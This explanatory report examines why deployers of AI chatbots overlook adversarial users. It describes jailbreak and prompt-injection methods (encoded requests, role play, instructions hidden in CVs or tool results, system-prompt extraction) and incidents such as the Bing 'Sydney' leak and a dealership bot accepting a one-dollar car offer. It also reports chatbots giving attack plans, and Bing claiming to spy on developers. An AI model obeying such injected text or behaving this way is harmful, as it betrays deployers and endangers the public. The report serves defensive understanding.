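# Why organisations that deploy AI systems overlook users who trick them into harmful output

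## What does it mean to trick a deployed AI model?

Large language models are computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, shops, airlines, banks and public bodies have built such models into services that anyone can use by typing a question. Most users want an answer, but some want to make the model do what its operator set it up to refuse, such as insult the company, promise a discount that nobody approved or explain how to commit a crime. An adversarial user is someone who deliberately tries to get unwanted output, whether out of malice, curiosity, frustration or fun. Harmful output means text, images or actions from a model that hurt someone, break the law or damage the organisation running the service.

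The organisation that trains a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is its developer. The organisation that offers the model to users in a product or service is the deployer. A developer that runs its own chatbot is also a deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) notes that users' "goals may not align with the developer's goals". OpenAI uses "developer" there for customers who build products on its models, which this report calls deployers. In one of the document's examples, a user tells a car-selling assistant to sell a car for one dollar, and the correct response is to refuse. OpenAI has therefore planned for such users, but the company selling the cars may not have considered them.

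### How a deployer assembles a chatbot

Most deployers rent access to a model rather than train their own, and add parts around it. The model's developer has already given it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. This training covers the developer's concerns, such as malware and bombs, but not those of a particular deployer, such as a shop that doesn't want its assistant to discuss rival shops.

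The deployer writes rules of that kind in a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that is placed before the user's messages and usually hidden from the user. Security testers at Deutsche Telekom, the German telecoms company, gave typical examples in December 2023: write no emails, give no health tips, and "Only answer questions about the company and its products."

Many deployers also add guardrails, which are filters or rules outside the model that check what goes in or comes out. A guardrail may be a list of banned words or a second, smaller model trained to sort messages into safe and unsafe. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, say that the industry has largely settled on using such filters and monitoring in addition to the model's own training, because the training alone is not enough to prevent harmful output.

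Some chatbots can also use tools, which are programs that the model can call to do things like look up a parcel, search the web or issue a refund. A user who tricks a chatbot with tools can cause it to take harmful actions as well as write harmful text.

### The text the model receives

Larkfield, an invented garden shop, has an AI assistant with one tool, for looking up orders, and instructions to discuss only orders. A customer asks where order 4417 is, then asks for the assistant's honest opinion of the courier.

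Before the model produces a word, software joins the shop's instructions and the customer's message into a single sequence of text, with markers to show where each message begins and who sent it. For gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone may download, OpenAI has published the exact format. Simplified, and with the markers put into words, the Larkfield text would run like this:

> (A marker opens the system message.) General facts about the model, and today's date. (A marker closes it, and another opens the deployer's message.) You are the assistant of Larkfield Garden Supplies. Discuss only customers' orders. Be polite. You can look up an order by its number. (A marker closes it, and another opens the user's message.) Where is order 4417? It was due on Tuesday. And what do you honestly think of the courier you use? (A marker closes it, and another opens the assistant's message.)

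The text ends at the last marker, and the model continues it from there one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its first output will probably be a call to the order tool. The software runs the lookup, appends the result as another message and passes the whole text back to the model. If the courier's driver typed a note into the delivery record, that note is now in the same sequence as Larkfield's rule, though neither Larkfield nor the customer wrote it.

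Developers do rank these sources by authority. In the gpt-oss format, the system message comes first, followed by the deployer, the user, the model's own earlier output and the tools. The Model Spec gives tool results and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it. In OpenAI's example, a user of a recipe app asks for sports news, and the assistant should steer the conversation back to cooking. By the same logic, the Larkfield assistant should report on the parcel and decline to review the courier.

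But the ranking is only something the developer has tried to train into the model. No separate component compares the instructions' ranks and discards the lower-ranked one. Conventional software keeps trusted commands apart from untrusted input, as Akinrele and Gowda point out, whereas a language model processes both within one context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. Larkfield's rule makes the model likely to refuse politely, but the customer's words also affect its response, and he can write as many as he likes. He might claim to work for the shop, wrap the question in a story, or argue that a view on the courier is really part of the order. The testers at Deutsche Telekom found that models refused a blunt demand but complied when the conversation started carefully and changed direction later.

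Most deployers never see their instructions and the customer's message joined into one text. A business that uses a model through the developer's interface can leave the formatting to the developer, as OpenAI says in its format guide. The business fills in one field for instructions and another for the customer's message, which fits the belief that a system prompt works like program code.

Two terms describe what the persistent customer is doing. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce output it was trained or instructed to refuse. A prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the deployer's. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if someone has hidden it in material the model processes, such as a web page or the driver's note. The terms overlap, and authors distinguish them in different ways. A customer who persuades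 the Larkfield assistant to drop its rule and follow his instructions has arguably done both.

### Why a refusal can give way

In safety training, the developer gives the model many requests and rewards it for refusing the harmful ones. This adjusts the model's internal numbers until it is likely to refuse requests of that sort. The result is a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed barrier, and it varies with the wording of everything in the context window.

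OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec is a target for its models' behaviour as well as a description of it, and that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use. A model may also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new setting.

The best-known account of how the tendency to refuse fails dates from the first months of public chatbots. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all long since superseded. They began with a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. Their attacker wants an on-topic answer to a request that the model would refuse, and tries to get it by sending an altered version of the request. The attacker can use only the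 chat window and cannot inspect the model or change the system prompt, which is roughly the position of any member of the public. The researchers drew their requests partly from the developers' own red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a hostile user would.

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes. One is that the aims of training compete. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an adversarial user can write a message that sets the first two aims against the third. If the message includes a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer, the model follows it, because training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Once the answer has begun in a willing tone, the model continues it, because a sudden refusal at that point would be unlike almost all the text it learned from. In one test, GPT-4 answered a quarter of 32 harmful requests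 when the prompt included wording rules that excluded the usual phrases of refusal. When the researchers reversed the rules to invite apology, it answered none.

They traced this conflict to the training objective. The published objective for InstructGPT, the earlier OpenAI model that they say GPT-4 builds on, penalises drift from the original text-predicting model and includes a term for predicting ordinary text well. Even during safety training, then, safety is traded off against those terms, and a larger model trained the same way has the same trade-off.

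Wei and colleagues called the other cause mismatched generalisation. A model first learns from a huge, varied body of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller and tidier one, so it can understand some kinds of input that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a standard computer encoding that turns readable text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the requests, which kept it safe. GPT-4 understood them and answered in about a third of cases, so the more capable model was more exposed to this attack. Training against one kind of attack did not close the gap either. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play, resisted every role-play attack in the set, but some other attacks still worked on it.

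The researchers acknowledged that these results are indirect evidence for the two causes, because they could not see inside commercial models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes "a prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for failure "insufficiently understood".

Another distinction from the 2023 work that matters for deployers is between making a model err and drawing out something it can do well. Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against them, had long dealt with the first kind of attack, such as an input that makes a system mislabel a picture. A jailbreak is the second kind, and the model works as the attacker intends.

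In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on digital security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, criticised the comparison between the two attacks, which he kept hearing from security colleagues. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL code into a field on a web page, such as the one for a surname, and the database executes it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately so that the database never executes the data, whatever it contains.

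Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but the same remedy does not work. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by separating commands from data, but a language model has no such division, "only ever 'next token'". He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older security term, the confused deputy, which means a component with privileges that someone without them tricks into misusing them.

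This moves the deployer's attention from the wording of a conversation to what the assistant can see and do. If the Larkfield assistant can see only the logged-in customer's orders, it cannot be tricked into revealing anyone else's address. If it can issue refunds, Larkfield should assume that a determined customer can get it to issue them, unless an ordinary program checks each one.

David C based the argument on how the models work. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different sources (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and tool) and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal state. Each passage appeared under every marker, so the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. They then took messages from 200 real conversations and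 labelled the users' words as tool output. If the markers determined which source the model's internal state reflected, the classifier should have identified the words as tool output. Across four models, it instead gave an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the words came from a user, and never more than 20 per cent that they came from a tool.

This amends the NCSC's account, because the models do carry an internal signal for who is speaking. But that signal depends more on how a passage sounds than on its label, and an attacker controls how a passage sounds. The signal also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make a model leak a file through a planted web page, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the planted command registered least as a user's words to 70 per cent where it registered most. Ye and colleagues also found that text registers less as system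 text the further it is from the start, and that extra markers do not help. A deployer who responds to each new embarrassment by adding a rule at the end of a long system prompt may therefore be putting it where it registers least as system text.

The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the researchers left larger ones to future work. Role confusion also may not explain every trick. A customer who tells the Larkfield assistant a sad story in his own voice isn't impersonating anyone, so the competing aims described in 2023 remain the better explanation in his case.

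Guardrails catch some of what the model lets through, but they have limits. David C warned against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. Wei and colleagues noted that a filter less capable than the model cannot flag an encoded message that only the model can decode. Stricter filters can also block legitimate users. Akinrele and Gowda cite work in which detectors flagged harmless messages because they contained words like "ignore". Such a detector could block a Larkfield customer who writes "please ignore my last message, I gave the wrong address", and the shop has far more customers like her than attackers.

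### Failures that involve no trick

Deployed models also go wrong when nobody is trying to trick them. If a customer asks the Larkfield assistant when her parcel will arrive, it might invent a date that isn't in the record. An assistant with wider powers, asked to "sort out" a late order, might cancel it without being told to. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to tidy their desktop, and the model deletes all the files on it.

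OpenAI sorts such risks by whether the model pursues the wrong goal, makes a mistake in pursuing the right one, or does harm by following an instruction. Under that scheme, the lost files and an attack hidden in a web page belong in the same category, because in both cases the model pursued a goal its user did not have. The scheme suits a developer looking for a fault to correct, but a deployer deciding whom to plan for needs to know whether there was an attacker, because an attacker who fails will try again with different words.

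Trickery is hardest to distinguish from cases where the model gives a harmful answer to a plain request. Between March and May 2026, Hussain and Vincent (2026) asked the public version of ChatGPT for help with surveillance for their paper *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 requests in plain language and 40 of 55 others written as jailbreaks. A model that gives a harmful answer after a jailbreak attempt may therefore have given the same answer without the jailbreak. Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to show what the system could produce, so neither figure is a general rate. The two sets also covered different scenarios, so the gap between them does not measure how much the jailbreaks added.

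## How often do users try, and how often do models give way?

Adversarial users are common enough that any organisation with a public chatbot should expect them. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, found that about a quarter of regular chatbot users in the UK had tried to get an answer that the chatbot first refused. How often such attempts work is harder to say, because it depends on who is attacking, how long they persist and what they want. In recent results, the success rate ranges from 1 per cent of attempts to all four of the chatbots tested.

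### Who tries to get past a refusal

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 adults through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. The sample closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these adults, 1,166 (35.7 per cent) used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot at least once a week. The researchers invited them to fill in a longer questionnaire, and 1,043 did. The researchers then removed people who failed a quality check, rushed through the questions or turned out not to use chatbots, which left 906.

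Someone who tries to get around a chatbot's refusal may not know the word "jailbreak", so the questionnaire covered the topic in steps. The first question was whether a chatbot had ever refused a task. Grosse and Ebert report that 351 of the 834 people who answered had been refused at least once. The next question, put only to those 351, was whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce what it had refused. Of those who answered, 107 had never tried, 114 had tried once and 117 had tried several times.

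The 231 who tried are about a quarter of the 906 regular users, or 28 per cent of the 834. They are also about two-thirds of the people who had been refused and answered the follow-up question, a share that may matter more to a deployer. The Larkfield assistant is allowed to discuss only orders, so it must refuse every customer who asks about anything else. If people push back against a shop's refusals as readily as they do against ChatGPT's, a narrow assistant could provoke more attempts than a general one. The survey can't show whether this happens, because it was about general chatbots, and 93 per cent of the sample used ChatGPT.

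Three motives came up about equally often: exploring what the chatbot could do and where its limits lay (129 people), entertainment (121), and getting specific information (120). About a hundred people gave more than one of these. One respondent was writing a book with the chatbot's help and wanted a gory scene. Another, who knew that the chatbot had misread the request, said, "I was doing nothing wrong."

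Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking" does. The difference matters less to a deployer than it may seem, because a bored customer who gets the Larkfield assistant to insult the shop and posts the result does as much damage as a hostile one. Grosse and Ebert also note that exploration can create a threat at work, where a chatbot may have access to customer records or the payroll.

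About a third of the men (168 of 520) had tried, compared with about a sixth of the women (60 of 380). People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about chatbots were also more likely to have tried, as were very new and very long-standing users. Age made no significant difference. But when Grosse and Ebert put such traits into a regression model, none predicted who had tried, so a deployer could not use them to pick out its adversarial users in advance.

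The survey could overcount or undercount adversarial users. People reported their own behaviour from memory, and some may have preferred not to admit it, even anonymously. The definition includes people who were only correcting a misunderstanding, whom few deployers would call adversaries. But the follow-up question went only to people who remembered a refusal, so it missed anyone who disguised a request from the start and was never refused. It also asked only whether people had ever tried, so the share of conversations that involved an attempt is unknown, and the survey has no figure for how many attempts worked.

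The survey and screening results together imply that about one in eleven UK adults had tried by mid-2024, if the regular users who dropped out resembled those who stayed. Grosse and Ebert expected chatbot use to keep rising, so the share is probably higher now.

A deployer can have a problem at a far lower rate than that. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Larkfield's assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month and the customer tries to trick it in one of every thousand. The shop would face twenty attempts a month, and once someone posts a successful one online, other customers can copy it.

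### Users who ask about poisons and weapons

A much smaller group of users wants help with serious violence. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. According to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, the newspaper's sources included current and former employees of the major AI companies and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most requests were about poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of them "deadly accurate".

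OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that it refers such requests to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real.

Pearl dates the requests in the report to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* dates them from that summer onwards. Pearl adds that the newspaper did not fully explain how the requests were detected, but strongly implied that they came from real use rather than tests. Users made similar requests to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the report, says it was unclear whether these users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots.

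None of these accounts reports how many of the users needed a trick. Some may have asked in plain language, as Hussain and Vincent did. The "hundreds" are therefore people who sought dangerous help, only some of whom may have been jailbreaking.

They are a minute share of ChatGPT's users, who numbered more than 100 million within two months of its launch. But the count covers only requests that somebody noticed, and frequency is a poor guide to this kind of harm because a single user who succeeds could kill people. According to The Decoder, OpenAI classed GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, and employees kept finding problematic responses after the release. OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that would block health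 researchers.

### What persistent testers obtained

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, wrote in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. In spring 2026 it tested this claim on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) dates the test to May.

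GAO's investigators picked the four chatbots using survey and web-traffic data. They then randomly assigned two to a scenario in which an explosive device causes mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The chatbots refused some requests, and in some cases the services removed information or suspended an account. The investigators still got usable information from all four, in less than 12 hours of testing each. GAO published the results on 18 November 2026 but withheld the prompts and did not disclose which chatbot had produced which plan.

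GAO researched the plans, visited the sites and consulted experts, and judged the plans largely viable. The plans also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event. The investigators had put the plans together themselves, adding material from outside sources and their own experience to what the chatbots provided.

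Four out of four is a strong result, but the test was very small, with only one scenario per chatbot. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to establish statistical significance or rank the companies. Anthropic also objected that GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot, which would have shown how much the chatbots added to what anyone can find by searching. GAO agreed that this would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its investigation. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* reports that Anthropic conceded the central point, that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system.

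The test also shows how much a success rate depends on what is counted. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Kevin Walsh of GAO describes discussing more than 300 of the agency's prompts with one of the companies. By the company's count, about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirection towards something safer. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three, less than 1 per cent, that fell short of its policies. GAO maintained that ChatGPT had still eventually provided information that could be used in an attack. A company that counts messages can report that its safeguards nearly always worked, even though the user eventually got the harmful information he wanted.

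The companies' monitoring also did not stop the investigators before the testing ended. One company suspended an investigator's account afterwards. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors.

Researchers at Cisco, the network equipment company, needed much less persistence. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that they bypassed the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation and obtained information about biological weapons. Their highest success rate was 88 per cent, and no model was fully resistant. GAO's test was stricter because it required enough detail for a plan that experts would consider workable, which is harder to get than an answer the chatbot should have refused.

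### Tests of a deployer's own rules

GAO and Cisco tested prohibitions that developers had trained into their models, not rules that a deployer had added.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested how well models follow such a rule. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt, with an order never to reveal it to anyone, then tried to extract it. They tested 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses access to models from many developers, and fixed the list on 6 October 2026. It included models from the leading companies, cheap models and models specialised in role play. The earlier studies of this type that they list each covered two to ten models.

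The attacker was an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps. It was built on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a human researcher steered it. Like any customer, it could only send messages to the target, though it could change its approach after a refusal. Most attempts consisted of a single message. The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models, which is 82 per cent of the total and 86 per cent of those that could answer. Another 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio, and the remaining 50 did not reveal the code.

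Much of this took little human effort. The researcher once left the agent running by itself for about five and a half hours, and it broke 59 models that had withstood the earlier attempts.

Serpa and colleagues take a leak to show that, at least once, the model put a user's request above an explicit instruction from the deployer. They count a model as broken if it gave up the code once, so 82 per cent is not the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The code was a meaningless string, and a model might guard a credit-card number better. A leak also doesn't show that the same model would help someone build a weapon.

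Serpa and colleagues cite two studies of finished products that support the same conclusion. Ogundoyin and colleagues studied 14,904 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions, and found that 92.2 per cent were vulnerable to having their system prompts extracted. Liu and colleagues attacked 36 commercial applications built on language models and found 31 of them vulnerable. Ten of the vendors confirmed the faults.

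A leak of Larkfield's system prompt would be a small embarrassment if the prompt only told the model to be polite and stick to orders, but it would be serious if the shop had put a password there.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) examined hiring systems, which make more consequential decisions. The researchers had four models assess 210 CVs for 14 kinds of job and tested two kinds of attacker. One was an insider, such as an ordinary recruiter who tells the model to waive a requirement that only an administrator may waive. The other was a candidate who hides an instruction to the model in his CV, as in David C's example. Without proper controls, the models complied with about 65 per cent of the insiders' requests and about 96 per cent of the instructions in CVs.

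Better controls cut those rates to 1 per cent and to below 6 per cent. In the design that Roy and colleagues propose, the software around the model checks who the user is and tells the model what that person may authorise, regardless of what they claim in the message. It also separates the CV's text from the instructions and marks it as evidence that cannot change the rules. Refusing every request for an exception would not have worked, because the same sentence can be an attack from a recruiter and a valid order from an administrator. The researchers therefore measured both how often the models resisted recruiters' attacks and how often they obeyed administrators' valid orders.

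The size of the improvement is a little surprising, given Ye and colleagues' finding that extra markers do not help. Roy and colleagues marked the text but also spelled out what each source was allowed to change, which may explain the difference. The benefit varied between models and situations, however. Even 6 per cent would be a lot for a large employer. If 500 candidates each hid an instruction, up to 30 might succeed. An attack could also distort the model's stated reasons without changing its decision, and a recruiter who looks only at the decisions would miss this.

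A candidate who attacks in this way relies on an innocent employee to give his text to the model, instead of using the model himself. Employees often do this. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 39 per cent of those who used chatbots at work had given them material that someone else had created. About 12 per cent had both done this and connected the chatbot to other programs, such as their email or calendar. A deployer that counts only its hostile users will therefore underestimate how many people can attack its system.

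### Where models have become harder to trick

The leading developers have probably made progress since the GAO test. All four companies told the agency that they had improved their products. OpenAI sent the requests behind the 325 responses to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The new model generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives, and it refused the ones that had led to the three bad responses. GAO's report contains no independent verification of OpenAI's check. The test was also fairly easy, because a real attacker would have changed the wording after a refusal, as GAO's investigators did in the spring.

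The test by Serpa and colleagues is independent evidence that some models resist pressure better than others. Fifty models kept the code under at least as much pressure as had made the other 296 reveal it. This suggests that the 50 give more weight to the deployer's instructions, though an untried approach might still work on them. Models from famous developers can also fail. Three of Google's older Gemini 2.5 models revealed the code, and OpenRouter still listed all three in October 2026.

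How much a small deployer benefits from this progress depends first on which model it rents. If it rents the newest model from a leading developer, it also gets that model's training to refuse requests for bombs and poisons. If it chooses an older or cheaper model, it may be renting one of the 296. In either case, the developer's training does not cover Larkfield's own rules.

Some of the protection on a developer's own chatbot also sits outside the model, and a deployer that rents the model may not get it. SpaceXAI told GAO that it moderates different kinds of account differently, and that GAO's paid American accounts counted as lower risk. OpenAI could ban the people who asked about poisons because they had ChatGPT accounts, but a shop that lets anyone chat without logging in has no account to suspend.

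Roy and colleagues achieved the largest improvement measured in these tests by changing the information the surrounding software gave the models about who was asking and what that person was allowed to decide. The four models themselves stayed the same. A small employer could do much the same without waiting for a better model, if someone there has considered that a job applicant might be an attacker.

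## What did deployers overlook in the known incidents?

Most deployers in the best-known incidents had expected some misuse and prepared for it. They usually overlooked users who came with a purpose unrelated to the product, or who found one when the product disappointed them. Five incidents since 2016 have left enough evidence to compare the deployer's preparations with what users did.

### Tay, March 2016

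Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter (now X) more than six years before ChatGPT, and it was far more primitive than today's language models. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Microsoft designed it to imitate a good-natured young American woman and give entertaining replies. Within hours of its first conversations with Twitter users, Tay was repeating racially and politically charged remarks, and then it began to produce its own. A company spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

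Microsoft took Tay offline. On 25 March Peter Lee, the corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post. He wrote that Microsoft had stress-tested Tay, specifically to make conversations with it a positive experience, and had prepared for many types of abuse but missed this one. Tay would return, he wrote, only when the company was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

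If Lee's account is right, Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not the one that occurred. Lee did not list them, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the preparation was. But testing whether people enjoy talking to a chatbot is a poor way to find overlooked abuses, because it relies on people who want a pleasant conversation. The spokesperson's word "coordinated" points to another gap. On Twitter, anyone could see which remarks Tay had repeated and try the same thing, whereas testers who each talk to a chatbot alone don't learn from one another in that way.

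### Bing Chat, February 2023

Seven years later Microsoft was more careful. On 7 February 2023 it added a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing, at first only for a limited group from a waiting list. In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) promised to use the work of its researchers, engineers and policy experts to reduce the risks, and said it wanted real-world feedback as it expanded the preview to millions of people in the following weeks.

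Two different things then went wrong, and press coverage often treated them as one. The first was manipulation by a user. On 9 February Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, published part of Bing Chat's system prompt, which a user named Kevin Liu had extracted by prompt injection. The prompt gave the chatbot an internal name, Sydney, and told it to keep the name secret. It also ruled out jokes and poems for influential politicians. If a user asked to see the rules, as Liu had, or to change them, the chatbot was supposed to decline because they were "confidential and permanent". A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed on 14 February that the text was genuine, according to a copy of Ars Technica's report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures.

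Microsoft had therefore foreseen users like Liu, but it seems to have overlooked how little a written rule would do to stop them. Serpa and colleagues later found the same weakness on a much larger scale.

The other failure was the chatbot's strange behaviour in conversation. *Bing Unbound* (2023), a roundup of examples, describes how a reporter from The Verge asked for gossip about Microsoft and the chatbot claimed to have watched its developers through their webcams. When a New York Times reporter talked to it about psychology and asked about its inner desires, it declared its love for him and told him that he and his wife did not love each other. Both reporters were probing, and a journalist who wants a story may count as a mildly adversarial user. But the roundup does not describe either of them telling the chatbot to abandon its instructions, and a lonely or curious person might have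 asked similar questions.

A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* (2023) reported that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit the tone Microsoft had designed. Microsoft suggested that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, which can happen without an adversary. It also suggested that the model sometimes copied the user's tone, which an adversarial user can exploit and an upset user can trigger by accident. Microsoft added that getting the model to copy a user's tone in this way took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it".

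In the same post, Microsoft also admitted that it "didn't fully envision" people using the chat for "social entertainment" and for finding out about the world in general. Some chats had lasted two hours. Microsoft had added the chat to a search engine, which people normally leave once they have an answer. The company had planned for misuse of a search tool, but many people wanted someone to talk to, and some of them wanted to see how the chat would react.

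A week and a half into the preview, Microsoft capped chats at five turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. It defended the cap in another post in the *The new Bing & Edge* series, saying its data showed that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. That 1 per cent is still awkward for Microsoft, because even if the count includes Bing's replies, those chats ran to at least 25 questions, well past the 15 at which the trouble had started. Millions of conversations would include tens of thousands like them.

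In its next update Microsoft called the failures "a handful of cases" and wrote that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate chats. It argued that it ran a limited public preview to find them. This defence is partly fair, since the preview did reveal the problem before the product reached everyone. Many users wanted longer chats back, and Microsoft began to raise the limits. The cap also addressed only one of the two failures, because it prevented two-hour conversations but someone who wants to extract a system prompt may need only one message.

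### Chevrolet of Watsonville, December 2023

At least three organisations were involved in the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California. OpenAI trained the model. Fullpath, which sells marketing software to car dealers, connected the model to dealers' stock lists and customer records and sold the result as a chatbot. The dealership put the chatbot on its site, which, according to Fullpath, meant adding a snippet of code. Fullpath and the dealership were both deployers, and each could have assumed that one of the other organisations had thought about misuse.

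In its launch announcement, Fullpath (2023) gave examples of the questions it expected. One customer might ask for the best car for a family of five for $22,000 or less, and another might say their car had broken down. Fullpath did not mention misuse, though few companies would in a press release. It also praised ChatGPT's ability to handle anything "from coding and writing essays to lesson plans".

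In December, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was thinking of buying a car and browsing the dealership's Chevrolet Bolts. He noticed that the chat window was "powered by ChatGPT" and, to see how general it was, asked it to write a computer program, which it did. He posted screenshots, someone else copied them to X, and other people came to try the chatbot. One of them, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with whatever he said and to call each answer a binding offer. It then accepted his bid of one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe, which VentureBeat lists at $58,195 and upwards. Business Insider noted that the deal was not legally binding. OpenAI's later Model Spec example of the one-dollar car is almost the same case.

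Fullpath learned of the problem from an automatic alert about unusual traffic, and its staff shut down the chatbot on that dealer's site. VentureBeat reports that other dealerships using the same chatbot had similar trouble and began to disable it. When The Autopian, a website about cars, tested Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the first posts, they refused almost all requests unrelated to cars. A salesperson at the Watsonville dealership told Business Insider that staff had noticed strange activity on the website but knew little more. General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, responded with a statement about the "incredible opportunities" of generative AI.

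Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, defended the chatbot in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (2023). He reported hundreds of attempts to hack it, all of which failed, and 3,000 attempts to make it say silly things, 99 per cent of which failed. He also told Business Insider that it had never disclosed a dealer's confidential data. These are the company's own claims. A Business Insider reporter who looked at some of the logs confirmed only that the chatbot had often refused silly requests and insisted on talking about cars. Those refusals are evidence that Fullpath had told the model to keep to its subject, and the disclaimers that Horwitz mentions suggest that the company had also thought about wrong prices.

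Even if his count is right, one per cent of 3,000 attempts is about 30 successes, and a handful of posts were enough to make the chatbot famous. As in GAO's later dispute with OpenAI, a rate per message doesn't account for users who keep trying, and Horwitz said these users were "at it for hours".

Horwitz concluded that "Real shoppers don't do this stuff." This is the clearest statement of a deployer's assumption in any of these cases, and White's story contradicts it. White was a real shopper who was looking at cars when he saw the label on the chat window and learned from it that he was using a general-purpose model. Horwitz is probably right that most customers ask about brake lights and service appointments, but anyone can use a public website, including people who would never buy a car and had come because of a joke on X.

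Horwitz wrote that Fullpath had added measures to stop such attempts, and he offered dealers a free trial "in honor of the viral traffic". The episode was partly an advertisement for Fullpath, even though it made the dealership a target of jokes.

### DPD, January 2024

A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel delivery company DPD, got its chatbot to swear at him and insult the company. He had not come to test it, but he started trying to find out what it could do because, as he said in a comment quoted by the British news site JOE, "I was getting so frustrated at all the things it couldn't do". He asked for a joke, then for poems about the company's poor service, and after a few more messages the chatbot swore. One poem described a useless chatbot named DPD and ended with everyone rejoicing when the company shut it down. More than a million people saw his post about the exchange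 within 24 hours.

DPD had some grounds for confidence. According to IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, DPD said it had run an AI element in its customer chat "successfully for a number of years", alongside human staff, and attributed the episode to an error after a system update. In the version of the statement quoted by Fortune (2024), DPD said the update had taken place the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI element and was updating it.

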